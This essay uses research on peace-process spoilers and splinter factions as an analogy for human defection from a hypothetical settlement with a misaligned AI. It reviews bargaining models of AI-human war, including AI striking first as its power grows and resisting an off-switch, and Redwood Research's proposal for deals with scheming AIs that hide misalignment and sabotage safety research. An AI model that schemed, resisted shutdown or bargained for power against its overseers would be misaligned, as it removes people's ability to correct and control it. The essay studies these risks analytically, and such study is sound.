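# Peace-process spoilers and splinter factions as a model for human defection from a settlement with an AI

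## What are peace-process spoilers, and what would a settlement with an AI be?

In August 1993 the government of Rwanda and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles, signed the Arusha Accords to end a three-year civil war that had killed about 10,000 people. The two sides agreed to share power and merge their armies, with the Front supplying half of the officers. The Front had vetoed a role in the new government for the CDR, an extremist Hutu party that in any case rejected any compromise with the Front. In 1994 Hutu extremists launched a genocide to stop the accords from taking effect, and over 800,000 Rwandans died in less than three months. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000), Stephen John Stedman calls groups like the CDR spoilers.

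The same trouble could arise over an agreement with an AI. Some researchers have proposed that people might bargain with a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it or live with it, in addition to trying to control it. Even if they reached a bargain and most of the humans concerned wanted to keep it, one laboratory, government or armed group might not, and it could perhaps break the bargain for everyone else. Nobody has ever made such a settlement, so there are no direct cases to study, but there is a long record of peace agreements and of the factions that attacked them. None of those agreements had a party like an AI, so any lesson drawn from them is an inference by analogy and needs checking at each step.

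### Stedman's definition and his types

In his 1997 article *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, the political scientist Stedman defined a spoiler as a leader or party that believes an emerging peace threatens its power, worldview or interests and uses violence to undermine it. Both the belief and the violence are necessary, so a politician who only votes against an agreement is not a spoiler, and neither is a bandit who robs a peacekeepers' convoy for its cargo.

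Stedman also reserves the word "spoiler" for the period after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement. Before then, opponents of peace may be called combatants, rebels or terrorists, but there is no peace process for them to spoil. He is making a causal claim as well as defining a term: "Peace processes create spoilers." The parties to a civil war rarely come to want peace at the same time, they disagree about its terms, and a negotiated peace often leaves some leaders and factions without what they fought for. Signing an agreement therefore turns some combatants into its enemies, and better drafting will not always prevent this. Stedman remarks that even the most perfectly designed power-sharing institutions are useless if one of the parties does not want to share power.

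He first sorts spoilers by whether they are inside or outside the agreement. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and fails to honour it. UNITA, the rebel movement in Angola, signed the Bicesse Accords in 1991 and went back to war in 1992 after losing the election. An outside spoiler is excluded from the agreement or chooses not to join, and attacks it, as the CDR did. Inside spoilers tend to work by stealth, because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. They comply enough to look sincere and keep enough of their army to fight again. Outside spoilers tend to use open violence. They murder moderates, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and look for allies among hardliners in the army and the police.

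Spoilers also differ in what they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded aim, such as the redress of a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. It may still make heavy sacrifices for a small demand that it refuses to trade away. Stedman's example is RENAMO, the rebel movement in Mozambique, which stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections but eventually joined parliamentary politics, accepted defeat at the polls and disarmed. A total spoiler, such as the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, wants all the power and will not change its mind, so it signs agreements only as a tactic. A greedy spoiler, the type to which Stedman assigns UNITA, falls between the two. Its aims grow when the likely losses and risks are low and shrink when they are high.

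Finally, Stedman asks whether the desire to wreck the agreement comes from the leader or the followers. If it comes from the leader, a change of leader may be enough. In Stedman's account, a settlement of the war in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. If the desire comes from the followers, the leader may command them but not be free to defy them. Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, signed the Arusha Accords but then held back from carrying them out because he feared his own followers would attack him.

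Analysts at the time disagreed about whether Habyarimana was a pragmatist constrained by the extremists or an extremist playing for time, and his conduct fitted both readings. This kind of ambiguity is the weak point of Stedman's typology in practice. He matches each type of spoiler with a way of handling it, from concessions to force, so misreading a party's motives leads to the wrong remedy, and those who must judge the motives have only the party's behaviour and rhetoric to go on. Stedman calls his findings provisional. They come from five cases in the 1990s, all with the United Nations as the main custodian, his word for an outside body or state that oversees an agreement and manages those who threaten it.

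### Wrecking a deal and cheating on it

Requiring violence excludes many of the ways an agreement can go wrong. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of an article in the journal *Conflict, Security and Development*, uses "spoiler" for anyone who sets out to hinder, delay or undermine a settlement, by any means and for any motive. On that definition, a diaspora or a government can be a spoiler without using violence. But even this broader definition requires an intention to obstruct, which many breaches lack.

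A laboratory might agree with its rivals not to train AI models above a certain level of capability, then secretly train one to make money. It wouldn't object to the agreement and would probably like it to last, since a banned model is worth most to its owner while everyone else obeys the ban. This is defection for gain. "Defection" covers any breach of a settlement by someone it is meant to bind, whatever the reason. Spoiling is the narrower case in which somebody uses violence to bring the settlement down. The CDR's attack was both, because the accords were supposed to bind the whole country, including the people who hated them.

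Stedman describes signatories of peace agreements whose position is close to the laboratory's. When a party signs and then fails to meet its obligations, its motive can be hard to tell from outside. It may simply be afraid to disarm first. It may have signed as a tactic, intending to overturn the agreement if it does not come to power. Or it may want the settlement to succeed but hold something back in the hope of gaining a larger share of the spoils or an edge in the coming election.

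The two kinds of defector call for different answers. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim argues that any treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be vulnerable to defection because the possible advantage from breaking it is so large. He proposes a public agreement to punish defectors by more than they gained. This makes sense for the profit-seeking laboratory, which will compare the profit with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in four, only a penalty of more than four times the profit will deter it. A movement that would accept its own ruin to prevent a settlement makes no such comparison, and Stedman's total spoilers are close to this. A settlement that threatened only fines and sanctions would not restrain such a movement.

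An AI that has reached a settlement with humans may be unable to tell different kinds of human defectors apart. If it discovers a forbidden training run, it learns that some humans have broken the deal, but it may not learn why they did it or how many others knew.

### Why two sides that would both gain from a deal may fight

A settlement makes sense only if both sides do better by it than by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, works out when that would be true, using the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. He considers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and much stronger ones because the model doesn't apply to them,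 since they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

Two sides, A and B, contest a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot whoever wins. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. In Goldstein's example A has a 50% chance of victory and the war destroys 20% of the resources, so that war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to A. At even odds it is worth 0.4 to B as well. Those two values add up to only 0.8, because the fighting would burn the remaining 0.2, and this is what makes a bargain possible. A does better than war with any share above 0.4. B does better than war so long as A's share stays below 0.6. Any division between those limits leaves both sides better off than fighting. (Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). That is B's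 value for war, and A's share can rise to 1 minus that amount.)

The gap between the limits always equals *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The odds of victory shift both limits up or down without changing the gap. If A's chance of winning falls to 30%, war is worth 0.24 to A and 0.56 to B, and the possible deals give A between 0.24 and 0.44. The weaker party gets less, but there are still deals that both would accept.

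Wars still happen, and Goldstein gives three causes that he thinks would be especially strong between humans and AI. One is what he calls information failures, in which the two sides disagree about who would win. Because war destroys part of what is at stake, the sides can be slightly overconfident and still have a settlement that both prefer to war. In the example, if each side gives itself a 60% chance of winning, each values war at 0.48, and a pot of 1 can still satisfy both. If each gives itself 70%, each demands at least 0.56, and no division can satisfy both. Goldstein expects large disagreements because nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a probability of winning a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and even the developers have little insight into how these systems reach their decisions. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. He adds that some people may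 assume an AI will always be docile, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 100%.

Goldstein's second cause is power shifts, which can lead to conflict even if both sides know everything about the present. They create a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to conflict but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it. Suppose that humans and an AI are evenly matched today and agree to split the pot equally. If the AI's chance of victory later climbs to 90%, war becomes worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the humans, and the AI can renegotiate and push their share down toward that figure. Because the humans can foresee this, they may prefer to fight now, while the odds are even, and the AI, expecting that, may prefer to strike first. Goldstein expects such shifts because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, because they sometimes gain abilities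 suddenly, and because AI may come to speed up its own development. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI would lose power by accepting an off-switch and gain power by winning a right to improve itself, which makes it hard to compromise on either point.

The third cause, missing focal points, affects how bad a war gets more than whether it starts. Goldstein uses a small game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If one chooses total war and the other limited war, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Human enemies have often managed to limit wars by settling on conspicuous lines that both recognise, such as a coastline, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians or between nuclear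 and conventional weapons. These lines work partly because each side has something to lose if they are crossed. An AI might have no cities or civilians to lose, and its data centres might stand among our own cities and civilians.

In this analysis, A and B are single actors. Goldstein does think many AI systems might act together, for instance by polling one another online or pooling money. He sets aside competition among interests within a state because, he writes, such causes of war have less to do with the features of the party under attack, and we can do little now to guess the motives of particular future leaders or interest groups.

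Goldstein's model leaves out rivalries within the human side. That is reasonable for his purpose, but rivalries within one side destroyed the Arusha Accords. No one can name the faction that would turn against a settlement with an AI, or say what its grievance would be, but past wars can help show how often some faction turns against an agreement and what happens when it does. The omission matters more because Goldstein suggests dealing with power shifts by limiting the growth of AI capabilities. Such a limit has to hold for every developer who could exceed it, so its success depends on the rivalries among them.

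### The deals that researchers have proposed

The deals people have proposed with AIs are much more modest than a peace between humanity and its machines. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea as an exchange in which an AI agrees to be safe and useful and humans promise to compensate it. The idea assumes, among other things, that the AI could not simply take over, that it believes the offer, and that it thinks people could find out whether it had complied.

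Much of the later discussion builds on *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the paper, a schemer is a misaligned AI that acts strategically and hides what it is doing, and an early schemer is one with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. Its developer will also soon replace it with a more capable successor that may not share its goals, so a modest payment from humans could be the best offer it will ever get.

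On the human side of the deal, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI needs the foundation because it is not a legal person and cannot go to court over a broken contract. It therefore has to trust the trustees more than it trusts the developer. When people can verify some of the AI's cooperation, the AI may direct some of the money to harmless uses. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow for years, until better tools for examining AI systems can show whether this one kept its word.

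The AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and not try to take over the laboratory. It would also report the security holes it knows about and any signals that copies of the model use to collude.

Redwood Research takes its account of how this could fail from Fearon. Each side has private information and reasons to misrepresent it, and an AI that admits to scheming may weaken its bargaining position. Some goods may be impossible to divide, though the post treats this as rare. The main obstacle is commitment, because humans may struggle to make promises that an AI has reason to believe. A higher offer can make up for some doubt, until it looks too good to be true. Threats to human credibility include broken promises in a tense future with several competing developers, and a politically important part of the public that dismisses AI welfare or rights. The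 post comes no closer than this to discussing factions. It treats them as reasons for an AI to doubt the offer, and does not cover what happens if one of them attacks a deal that someone else has made.

The discussion in 2026 has mostly been about whether an AI could believe such an offer and whether it would want what is offered. Ram Potham, in *Making Credible Deals With AI* (2026), points out that the laboratory controls everything the AI sees. The laboratory could have faked the foundation's website and the signed contract, and the whole offer could be a trap to get the AI to confess. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, suggests training AIs to prefer, say, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100, so that if they turned out misaligned they would tend to take a modest payment over a gamble on rebellion. The bargaining model shows why this would help. In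 Goldstein's example, an AI that values resources in direct proportion to their amount will not settle for less than 0.4 of the pot. If the value it places on resources grows only with their square root, a certain 0.2 is worth as much to it as the gamble of war, and the range of possible deals doubles.

A little experimental evidence comes from a test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at the AI developer Anthropic. Transformer's 2026 news article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how they gave Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some versions also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. When they offered a deal, the model took it over 75% of the time, and the researchers paid out the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering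 the chance to take its objection to Fish. The test is therefore some evidence that a model will use a channel for dissent if it has one, but much weaker evidence that payment influences its behaviour.

Transformer also raises the question of whom one would be dealing with. A promise made by a model in one conversation may not bind it in other simultaneous conversations, or bind the next version. The AI's side could therefore have the same problem as a divided rebel movement, in which whoever agrees to a settlement may be unable to commit the rest.

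### From one model to all of humanity

All of these proposals concern small deals, in which one developer, or a few researchers with some money, promises something to one model. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) covers only arrangements that a small group of people can start. The developer can keep such a deal by paying, and the model by behaving, regardless of what other laboratories do. Outsiders could interfere, for instance by seizing the foundation's money, but the deal does not depend on everyone showing restraint.

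The kind of settlement with an AI that makes spoilers a serious worry would be an agreement in which humans and a misaligned AI each accept limits or make payments instead of fighting for control. The AI would have to be strong enough to inflict serious losses in a fight, which an early schemer is not. Humans might have to promise to give the AI a share of resources, stop building rival systems, or stop trying to shut it down. Such promises would mean little unless every laboratory, state and armed group able to break them refrained from doing so.

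This larger settlement is hypothetical. No one has negotiated one, and no institution has the authority to sign for humanity. People have not even agreed among themselves on how to govern AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, judges that structural barriers make proactive, coordinated governance of AI unlikely, and that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis. If that is right, humans would probably reach a settlement late and in a hurry, and many of the people it covered would have had no say in its terms. According to the article that GSDRC summarises, imposed peace processes can encourage spoiling.

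## How can a small faction's attack break a deal that both sides want?

Goldstein's bargaining model treats each side as a single player. Suppose the two sides have reached an agreement, but one contains a faction that wants the war to continue. The faction is too small to win the war and has no vote on the agreement, but it can plant a bomb. A bomb that kills twenty people barely changes who would win a war or what peace is worth. Why would the side that lost those people give up an agreement it still prefers to fighting?

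In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue that extremist violence is strategic and exploits the uncertainty between the more moderate groups trying to negotiate a peace. The people under attack already wonder whether their new partners mean to keep the agreement, and the attack gives them a reason to think they don't. The 2002 paper presents this argument as a game-theoretic model, and Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) restates its logic in words.

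### What the target learns from an attack

The model has a target, signatories and extremists. The target is the government or community that the extremists attack. The signatories, whom Kydd and Walter call moderates, are the leaders who made the agreement with the target and must restrain their own side. The extremists come from the signatories' side and want more than the agreement gives them.

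The signatories know whether they intend to keep the agreement, but the target does not. It fears that once it has given up territory or relaxed its controls, the signatories will go back to war from a better position. It can see whether a bomb goes off, but it sees little of what the signatories do about the extremists, because most arrests and threats inside another community happen out of its sight.

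The two sides first reach an agreement that leaves each open to cheating by the other. The extremists then attempt an attack, and the signatories either try to stop it or let it go ahead. The target sees whether an attack occurs, revises its opinion of the signatories, and decides whether to keep carrying out its part of the agreement.

Signatories who want the agreement to last have much more reason to stop the extremists than signatories who plan to break it. Attacks should therefore get through more often when the signatories are untrustworthy, so a target that suffers one should trust them less. The extremists don't have to trick anyone, because even a target that knows exactly why they attacked still has to ask why the signatories didn't stop them. For the same reason, Kydd and Walter warn that sincere own-side policing, in which a community restrains its own factions, may fail to save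 an agreement if one attack gets through.

This also explains why extremists may attack when relations are improving. In 1979, Iranian radicals took 52 Americans hostage in Tehran three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser and shook his hand in front of a camera. Kydd and Walter adopt the reading that the radicals acted because of this meeting, which made them see a real danger of reconciliation.

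An attack damages trust more when the target believes the signatories were strong enough to prevent it, because the target will then suspect that they chose not to act, rather than blame their weakness. In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter therefore find that extremists are most likely to succeed when the target thinks the signatories are strong, which is how they believe Israelis saw Yasser Arafat after his election victory in 1996.

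### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before any attack, the target thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the signatories are trustworthy. Untrustworthy signatories let an attack through with probability 0.8. Trustworthy signatories try to stop every attack, but strong signatories fail with probability 0.1 and weak signatories fail with probability 0.7.

Out of 100 agreements like this with strong signatories, 70 would have trustworthy signatories, and an attack would get through in 7 of those. The other 30 would have untrustworthy signatories, and an attack would get through in 24. A target that suffers an attack is therefore in one of 31 cases, only 7 of which have trustworthy signatories, so its trust should fall from 0.7 to 7/31, or about 0.23. With weak signatories, attacks would get through in 49 of the 70 trustworthy cases and still in 24 of the 30 untrustworthy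 ones, so trust should fall only to 49/73, or about 0.67.

In general, if *p* is trust before the attack, *f* is the probability that trustworthy signatories fail to stop an attack, and *u* is the probability that untrustworthy ones let it through, then by Bayes' rule trust after the attack is *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

Suppose the target will continue only if its trust is at least 0.5, which is the right threshold if it would lose as much by continuing with a cheat as it would gain by continuing with an honest partner. The agreement with weak signatories then survives the attack, while the agreement with strong ones collapses. In this example, a single successful attack ends the agreement if the signatories' failure rate is below about 0.34, meaning that they stop more than about two-thirds of attempted attacks.

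The target's response is reasonable. If it walks away from strong signatories after every attack, it ends 31 agreements in 100, and in 24 of those the other side was untrustworthy. In the other 7, the extremists have broken a deal that both sides wanted and would have kept. The target's tolerance of weak signatories also has a drawback, because it carries on with 24 untrustworthy partners out of 73.

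In this model, the signatories' weakness protects an agreement only because the target is judging their intentions. A target that mainly wants the bombs to stop has less use for honest partners who cannot stop them. In the example, attacks get through in 73 of 100 agreements with weak signatories, against 31 of 100 with strong ones. Kydd and Walter touch on this when they write that extremists want to show that the signatories "will not or cannot" stop terrorism. If inability alone is enough to make the target leave, a reputation for weakness will not save the deal.

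The threshold also depends on how much the target has at risk. If the target would gain *G* by continuing with an honest partner and lose *L* by continuing with a cheat, it should continue when its trust is above *L* / (*L* + *G*). The agreement with strong signatories would survive on trust of 0.23 only if *L* were less than about 0.29 of *G*. This is why Kydd and Walter advise reducing each side's vulnerability as well as building trust. An agreement can limit how far power shifts after it takes effect, for example by sharing offices or letting the weaker side keep some of its arms, and an outside power can penalize cheating by enforcing the terms.

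### What an inquiry can change

So far the target has judged the signatories only by whether an attack happened. It could also try to find out who carried out the attack and whether the signatories ordered it, tolerated it or tried to stop it. This is called attribution, and it can undo some of the damage.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inquiry clears trustworthy signatories with probability 0.9 and untrustworthy ones with probability 0.2. Of the 31 attacks under strong signatories, it clears on average 6.3 of the 7 trustworthy cases and 4.8 of the 24 untrustworthy ones. Trust in cleared signatories is therefore 6.3/11.1, or about 0.57, which is back above the threshold, so the agreement continues. The inquiry saves about six of the seven good agreements, but it also lets about five bad ones continue.

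If the inquiry were only somewhat less accurate, it could no longer save the deal. If it wrongly cleared untrustworthy signatories more than about 26% of the time, trust would stay below 0.5 even after an acquittal. The target's opinion of the inquiry matters as much as its real accuracy, since a target that suspects bias will assume the inquiry clears the guilty too often. An outside monitor may therefore have an advantage over an investigation by the signatories, and Kydd and Walter recommend third-party monitoring to reduce uncertainty about how the parties are behaving.

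An inquiry can also break an agreement. After the attack, the target's trust in weak signatories is still 0.67 if nobody investigates. If an inquiry fails to clear them, trust drops to about 0.20 and the target leaves, and about a fifth of the signatories it abandons this way are honest. Leaders who know they are weak but sincere therefore take a risk by inviting investigators, although they also have the best chance of being cleared.

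### The fighters who remain after the moderates leave

Attacks may continue for a reason that has little to do with whether the target trusts the other side. In *Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (2005), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita asks why violence often rises after a government makes concessions. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977, about 7 a year. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980, about 78 a year. The toll did not return to its earlier level in the 1980s.

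His model has a government and an armed movement with two factions, moderates and extremists, who differ only in how much they value outright victory. In each round the government offers concessions. The moderates accept or refuse, and then the extremists do. A faction that accepts disarms and comes out of hiding, so it cannot return to violence. The government then decides whether to deliver the promised concessions, while the former fighters decide whether to help it against those still fighting. The active fighters choose how much violence to attempt, and finally the government chooses how much to spend on stopping them. If neither side has defeated the other, another round begins.

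Moderates care less about total victory, so they will settle for less, and the government offers the least they will accept. Once they take the deal, the extremists control the campaign alone. Suppose the movement has 100 units of resources, and that extremists would put 80 of them into violence while moderates would put in 20 (these numbers are invented too). If the factions have equal influence, the movement puts in 50. After the moderates leave, the extremists put in 80% of whatever remains. If the movement loses 20 units when the moderates leave, violence rises to 64. If it loses 50, violence falls to 40, even though everyone still fighting is an extremist. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that violence may have fallen for this reason in Northern Ireland, where the splinter groups did not get the Provisional IRA's funds.

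In the model, a government accepts a deal that leaves it with a more violent enemy because former fighters can help it defeat that enemy. They know how the movement works, so their help makes the government more likely to succeed and gives it more reason to spend money on trying. Bueno de Mesquita's historical examples include the Italian state's use of former militants as informants against left-wing groups, and the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in British-ruled Palestine, which worked with the British against the more extreme Irgun and Lehi in the 1940s.

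The help also solves a commitment problem. Once the moderates have disarmed, the government would prefer to take their information and withhold its concessions. The moderates can respond by withholding their help. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to them in each round and helping leaves them 3 worse off. If they help, they gain 7 a round for as long as the conflict lasts. If they take the concession and refuse to help, they get 10 once and nothing afterwards. If the conflict has a 50% chance of ending in any round, it will last two rounds on average. Helping is then worth 14, more than the 10 they would get by refusing, so they help. If the chance is 80%, helping is worth only 8.75 and they don't. The government will break its word if the concessions are too large compared with what the help is worth.

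If the extremists disarmed along with the moderates, the government would no longer need anyone's help and would have no reason to keep its concessions in place. So in the equilibria that Bueno de Mesquita studies, the two factions never both accept concessions. The moderates' gains depend on the survival of the extremists they are supposed to help defeat. He infers that moderates may show good control over extremists before a deal and then be reluctant to eliminate them after it. This complicates Kydd and Walter's account, because signatories who let an attack through might intend to keep the agreement but want to protect their leverage.

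### A brief spike or a lasting rise

Both models predict violence around a peace agreement, but they differ on its timing. In Bueno de Mesquita's reading of Kydd and Walter, spoilers should cause a spike in violence while an agreement is being negotiated, and perhaps just after it, followed by a drop. In his own model, violence stays high for as long as the extremists keep fighting and have the means. He still expects the conflict to end sooner, because the government's improved chance of winning and the extremists' heavier violence both make a decisive result more likely. Both mechanisms could operate in the same conflict.

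The models also differ on whether attacks endanger the deal. In Kydd and Walter's model, an attack may lead the target to trust its partners less. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government expected violence when it made the offer, and it can observe directly whether the former fighters are helping. An attack therefore gives it no new reason to distrust them, and it will keep its side of the deal as long as they keep helping.

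Bueno de Mesquita tried to separate the two patterns with monthly figures for deaths from Palestinian attacks. For each major agreement, summit or election, he counted that month and the months on either side as an opportunity for spoilers. Between September 1993 and September 2000, attacks killed an average of 4.6 people a month during these periods and 4.5 at other times, a difference that was not statistically significant. He concludes that something besides spoiling contributed to the violence, such as extremists' growing control over the campaign.

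This is fairly weak evidence against a spike. The monthly totals varied so widely that his test could easily have missed a true difference of two or three deaths a month. The test also measures deaths, so it doesn't address Kydd and Walter's main claim, which is about how much trust an attack destroys. ETA's long campaign after 1978 fits a lasting rise better, but that is a single before-and-after comparison, and other scholars have blamed a "culture of violence" within the group.

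### Attacks meant for other audiences

A bombing during peace talks may have some other aim than wrecking them. Kydd and Walter (2006) describe terrorism as costly signalling. Threats are easy to make, and a weak group's enemies have reason to ignore them, so the group does something that a bluffer would not be willing to do. Of the five strategies they identify, attrition shows that the group can do an enemy serious harm, and intimidation shows that it can punish people who disobey it. The other three, spoiling, provocation and outbidding, are easier to confuse with one another when a peace agreement is at stake.

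Spoiling is meant to change the target's opinion of the signatories, while provocation is meant to make the target retaliate so indiscriminately that the extremists' own community turns against it. Madrid's repression after ETA attacks turned many Basques against the government, including some who did not condone the attacks. Kydd and Walter think provocation works best on governments capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government too scrupulous to retaliate against civilians will not respond as the extremists want, and one willing to commit genocide would destroy the people they hope to recruit.

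Outbidding is a contest for leadership within one side. It arises when two or more groups compete for the same supporters, who are unsure which group represents them best. An attack shows that a group is willing to make sacrifices to fight, whereas its rivals may be sellouts. Supporters may reward this even if they would accept a compromise themselves, because a hard-line negotiator can hold out for a better offer. They may also worry that the income and power of office will tempt their leaders to settle for too little. Rivals can easily make this accusation when a peace agreement puts the signatories into government.

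In outbidding, the enemy is almost incidental, and the attackers may not particularly want to destroy the agreement. If they do not, they are not spoilers under Stedman's definition. But the calculation of trust does not depend on their motive. If a faction sets off a bomb only to impress its neighbours, a target with strong partners will still reduce its trust from 0.7 to 0.23, provided such attacks are as good a guide to the signatories' intentions as attacks meant to wreck the deal.

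The motive matters more when the target chooses its response. If the target answers a spoiling attack with mass arrests or bombing, it may also give the extremists the benefits of provocation, and the signatories' followers will have a new reason to doubt that it wants peace. Kydd and Walter recommend retaliation narrow enough to spare the surrounding population. To counter outbidding, they suggest either making the peaceful groups visibly successful, for example by directing public services to their supporters, or encouraging the competing groups to unite. A united movement may be stronger, but it is also better able to make a peace deal and carry it out.

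### How much rests on the assumptions

The example assumes a target that weighs evidence correctly. Kydd and Walter point out that people tend to overreact to terrorism, and that democratic leaders are under pressure to respond visibly. A frightened electorate might ignore the difference between weak and strong signatories and blame both equally, and then the agreement with weak signatories would collapse too. An election can also replace a government whose trust is still at 0.6 with one whose trust is at 0.3. An AI in the target's position might weigh the evidence more calmly, though this is speculation, and it would not help strong signatories, because their agreement ended when the target applied Bayes' rule correctly.

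If the target can only continue or stop, agreements look more fragile than they need be. Suppose the signatories are strong and, after an attack, the target pauses its own concessions and watches for another period of the same length. If no attack gets through, its trust climbs from 0.23 back to about 0.57. A quiet period before the attack has the same effect, because it raises trust to 0.91 and the attack then lowers it only to 0.57. Extremists who want to break an agreement with strong signatories therefore have reason to strike early. With weak signatories they would have to keep attacking, because trust in the example would not fall below 0.5 until the seventh consecutive period with an attack.

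Pausing works less well if untrustworthy signatories know they are being tested. They could restrain the extremists for a while, just as Stedman's inside spoilers comply when it suits them. If they cut the probability of an attack from 0.8 to 0.3 during the pause, a quiet period would raise trust only from 0.23 to 0.27.

The target may also be able to change partners. Bueno de Mesquita's *The Terrorist Endgame* (2005) models a government that is unsure how well its former enemies can help against terrorism and can replace their leaders after seeing whether the effort succeeds. The threat of replacement gives those leaders a reason to help, beyond the concessions they have been promised. If the effort fails, the leaders can lose their position while the negotiations continue.

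It is harder to defend the assumption that the target knows how strong the signatories are. If it instead thinks they are equally likely to be strong or weak, an attack lowers its estimate of the chance that they are strong from 50% to about 30%. Its trust falls to 0.54, and the agreement narrowly survives. The agreement would have collapsed if, before the attack, the target had put the chance that they were strong above about 60%.

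The signatories' statements about their own strength cannot settle whether they could have prevented an attack, because their incentives change over time. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the government makes a better offer to moderates who have more control over their movement, so before a deal they gain by appearing to be in command. After an attack, they would do better to appear powerless. A government that made large concessions because they seemed able to deliver peace has little reason to believe them when they say they couldn't have prevented the attack.

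## How often do spoilers and splinter groups wreck peace agreements?

In 1991 the Colombian government signed a peace agreement with the EPL, one of several guerrilla groups it was fighting. Two others, the FARC and the ELN, did not sign and kept fighting. Apart from minor incidents, the government and the EPL stayed at peace until 2004, when fighting between them again killed at least 25 people in a year. The agreement lasted 13 years if only violence between the signatories counts, but it failed immediately if violence involving the groups that didn't sign counts too. Studies of how often peace agreements fail differ in whose violence they count, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

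### Partial peace

*Partial Peace* (Nilsson 2008) tested the common advice that mediators should bring every armed group into an agreement. The advice rests on the claims that a group left out will keep fighting and that its violence will drag the signatories back into war. Nilsson doubted the second claim because the parties who sign usually know who is missing, and if they sign anyway, they have presumably allowed for the chance that the missing group will attack.

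Her data cover 82 agreements in 40 internal conflicts, signed from 1989 to 2003 and followed to the end of 2004. She counts peace as over when fighting between the government and a rebel group kills at least 25 people in a calendar year, starting with the year after the signing. "Signatory peace" ends when the government fights a group that signed, and "overall peace" ends when it fights any group that was a party to the war before the agreement. She estimated how much excluding a group changed the risk of failure, adjusting for the length and intensity of the war, what it was about, power-sharing terms and the presence of peacekeepers.

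In wars with more than two parties, agreements that left out at least one party had an 84% higher risk of a breakdown in overall peace. For peace among the signatories, she estimated a 25% lower risk, but the effect was not statistically significant. She suggests that outside powers may have pressed reluctant parties into some of the all-inclusive deals, which would make those deals less stable.

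Nilsson also looked at each pairing of a government with a rebel group. After an agreement, groups that had not signed were twice as likely as signatories to be at war with the government. She estimates that a signatory could expect about eight years of peace and a non-signatory about two, though she calls these figures indicative only. Among signatories, the risk of a return to war was only 4.5% higher when an excluded group was fighting the government, a difference far from statistically significant. In Burundi, for instance, three rebel groups that signed an agreement in 2000 did not go back to war, even though two others kept fighting.

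Nilsson calls this outcome partial peace and concludes that fighting by excluded groups does not affect the signatories' commitment. Her data are too thin for so firm a conclusion, because they include only 33 cases in which signatories went back to war. When excluded groups fight, the signatories' risk of returning to war could be anywhere from about 60% lower to about 2.7 times as high, based on a 95% confidence interval calculated from the statistics she reports. The study could easily have missed a doubling of that risk. Her finding about overall peace is not very secure either, since it loses statistical significance when she adjusts for the number of parties in a different way. She does show that signatories often keep their peace while another group is still fighting.

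Nilsson's main analysis also leaves out groups that formed after the agreement, which would include many splinter factions. When she added new groups to her measure of overall peace, the results were much the same, but she reports no such check for signatory peace. The omission matters for one of her examples of success, the 1996 agreement between the Philippine government and the Moro National Liberation Front. The Front kept the peace while two groups excluded from the agreement fought on, although Nilsson notes that a faction of the Front also ended up fighting. *Fueling Factionalism?* (Duursma and Fliervoet 2020) describes large-scale defection from the Front to those two groups after the agreement, as well as two new splinter groups.

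A government can live at peace with one rebel group while it fights another. These data provide no evidence on whether an AI that had settled with most of humanity could likewise keep that peace while fighting the humans who stayed outside the settlement.

### Wars with many parties

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), the political scientist David Cunningham counted the parties that could block a settlement, which he calls veto players. Using monthly data on civil wars since the Second World War, he found that wars with more veto players last longer. He argues that with more veto players, fewer agreements are acceptable to everyone, each party knows less about the others' strength and intentions, alliances shift during the talks, and a party may hold out to get better terms by signing last.

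A war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two, according to Cunningham (2011) in *The effects of veto players on conflict severity*. His analysis of over 200 civil wars in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* also links more veto players to more deaths and shorter peace afterwards. He found only some support for the idea that wars last longer when the veto players are stronger or have more extreme aims.

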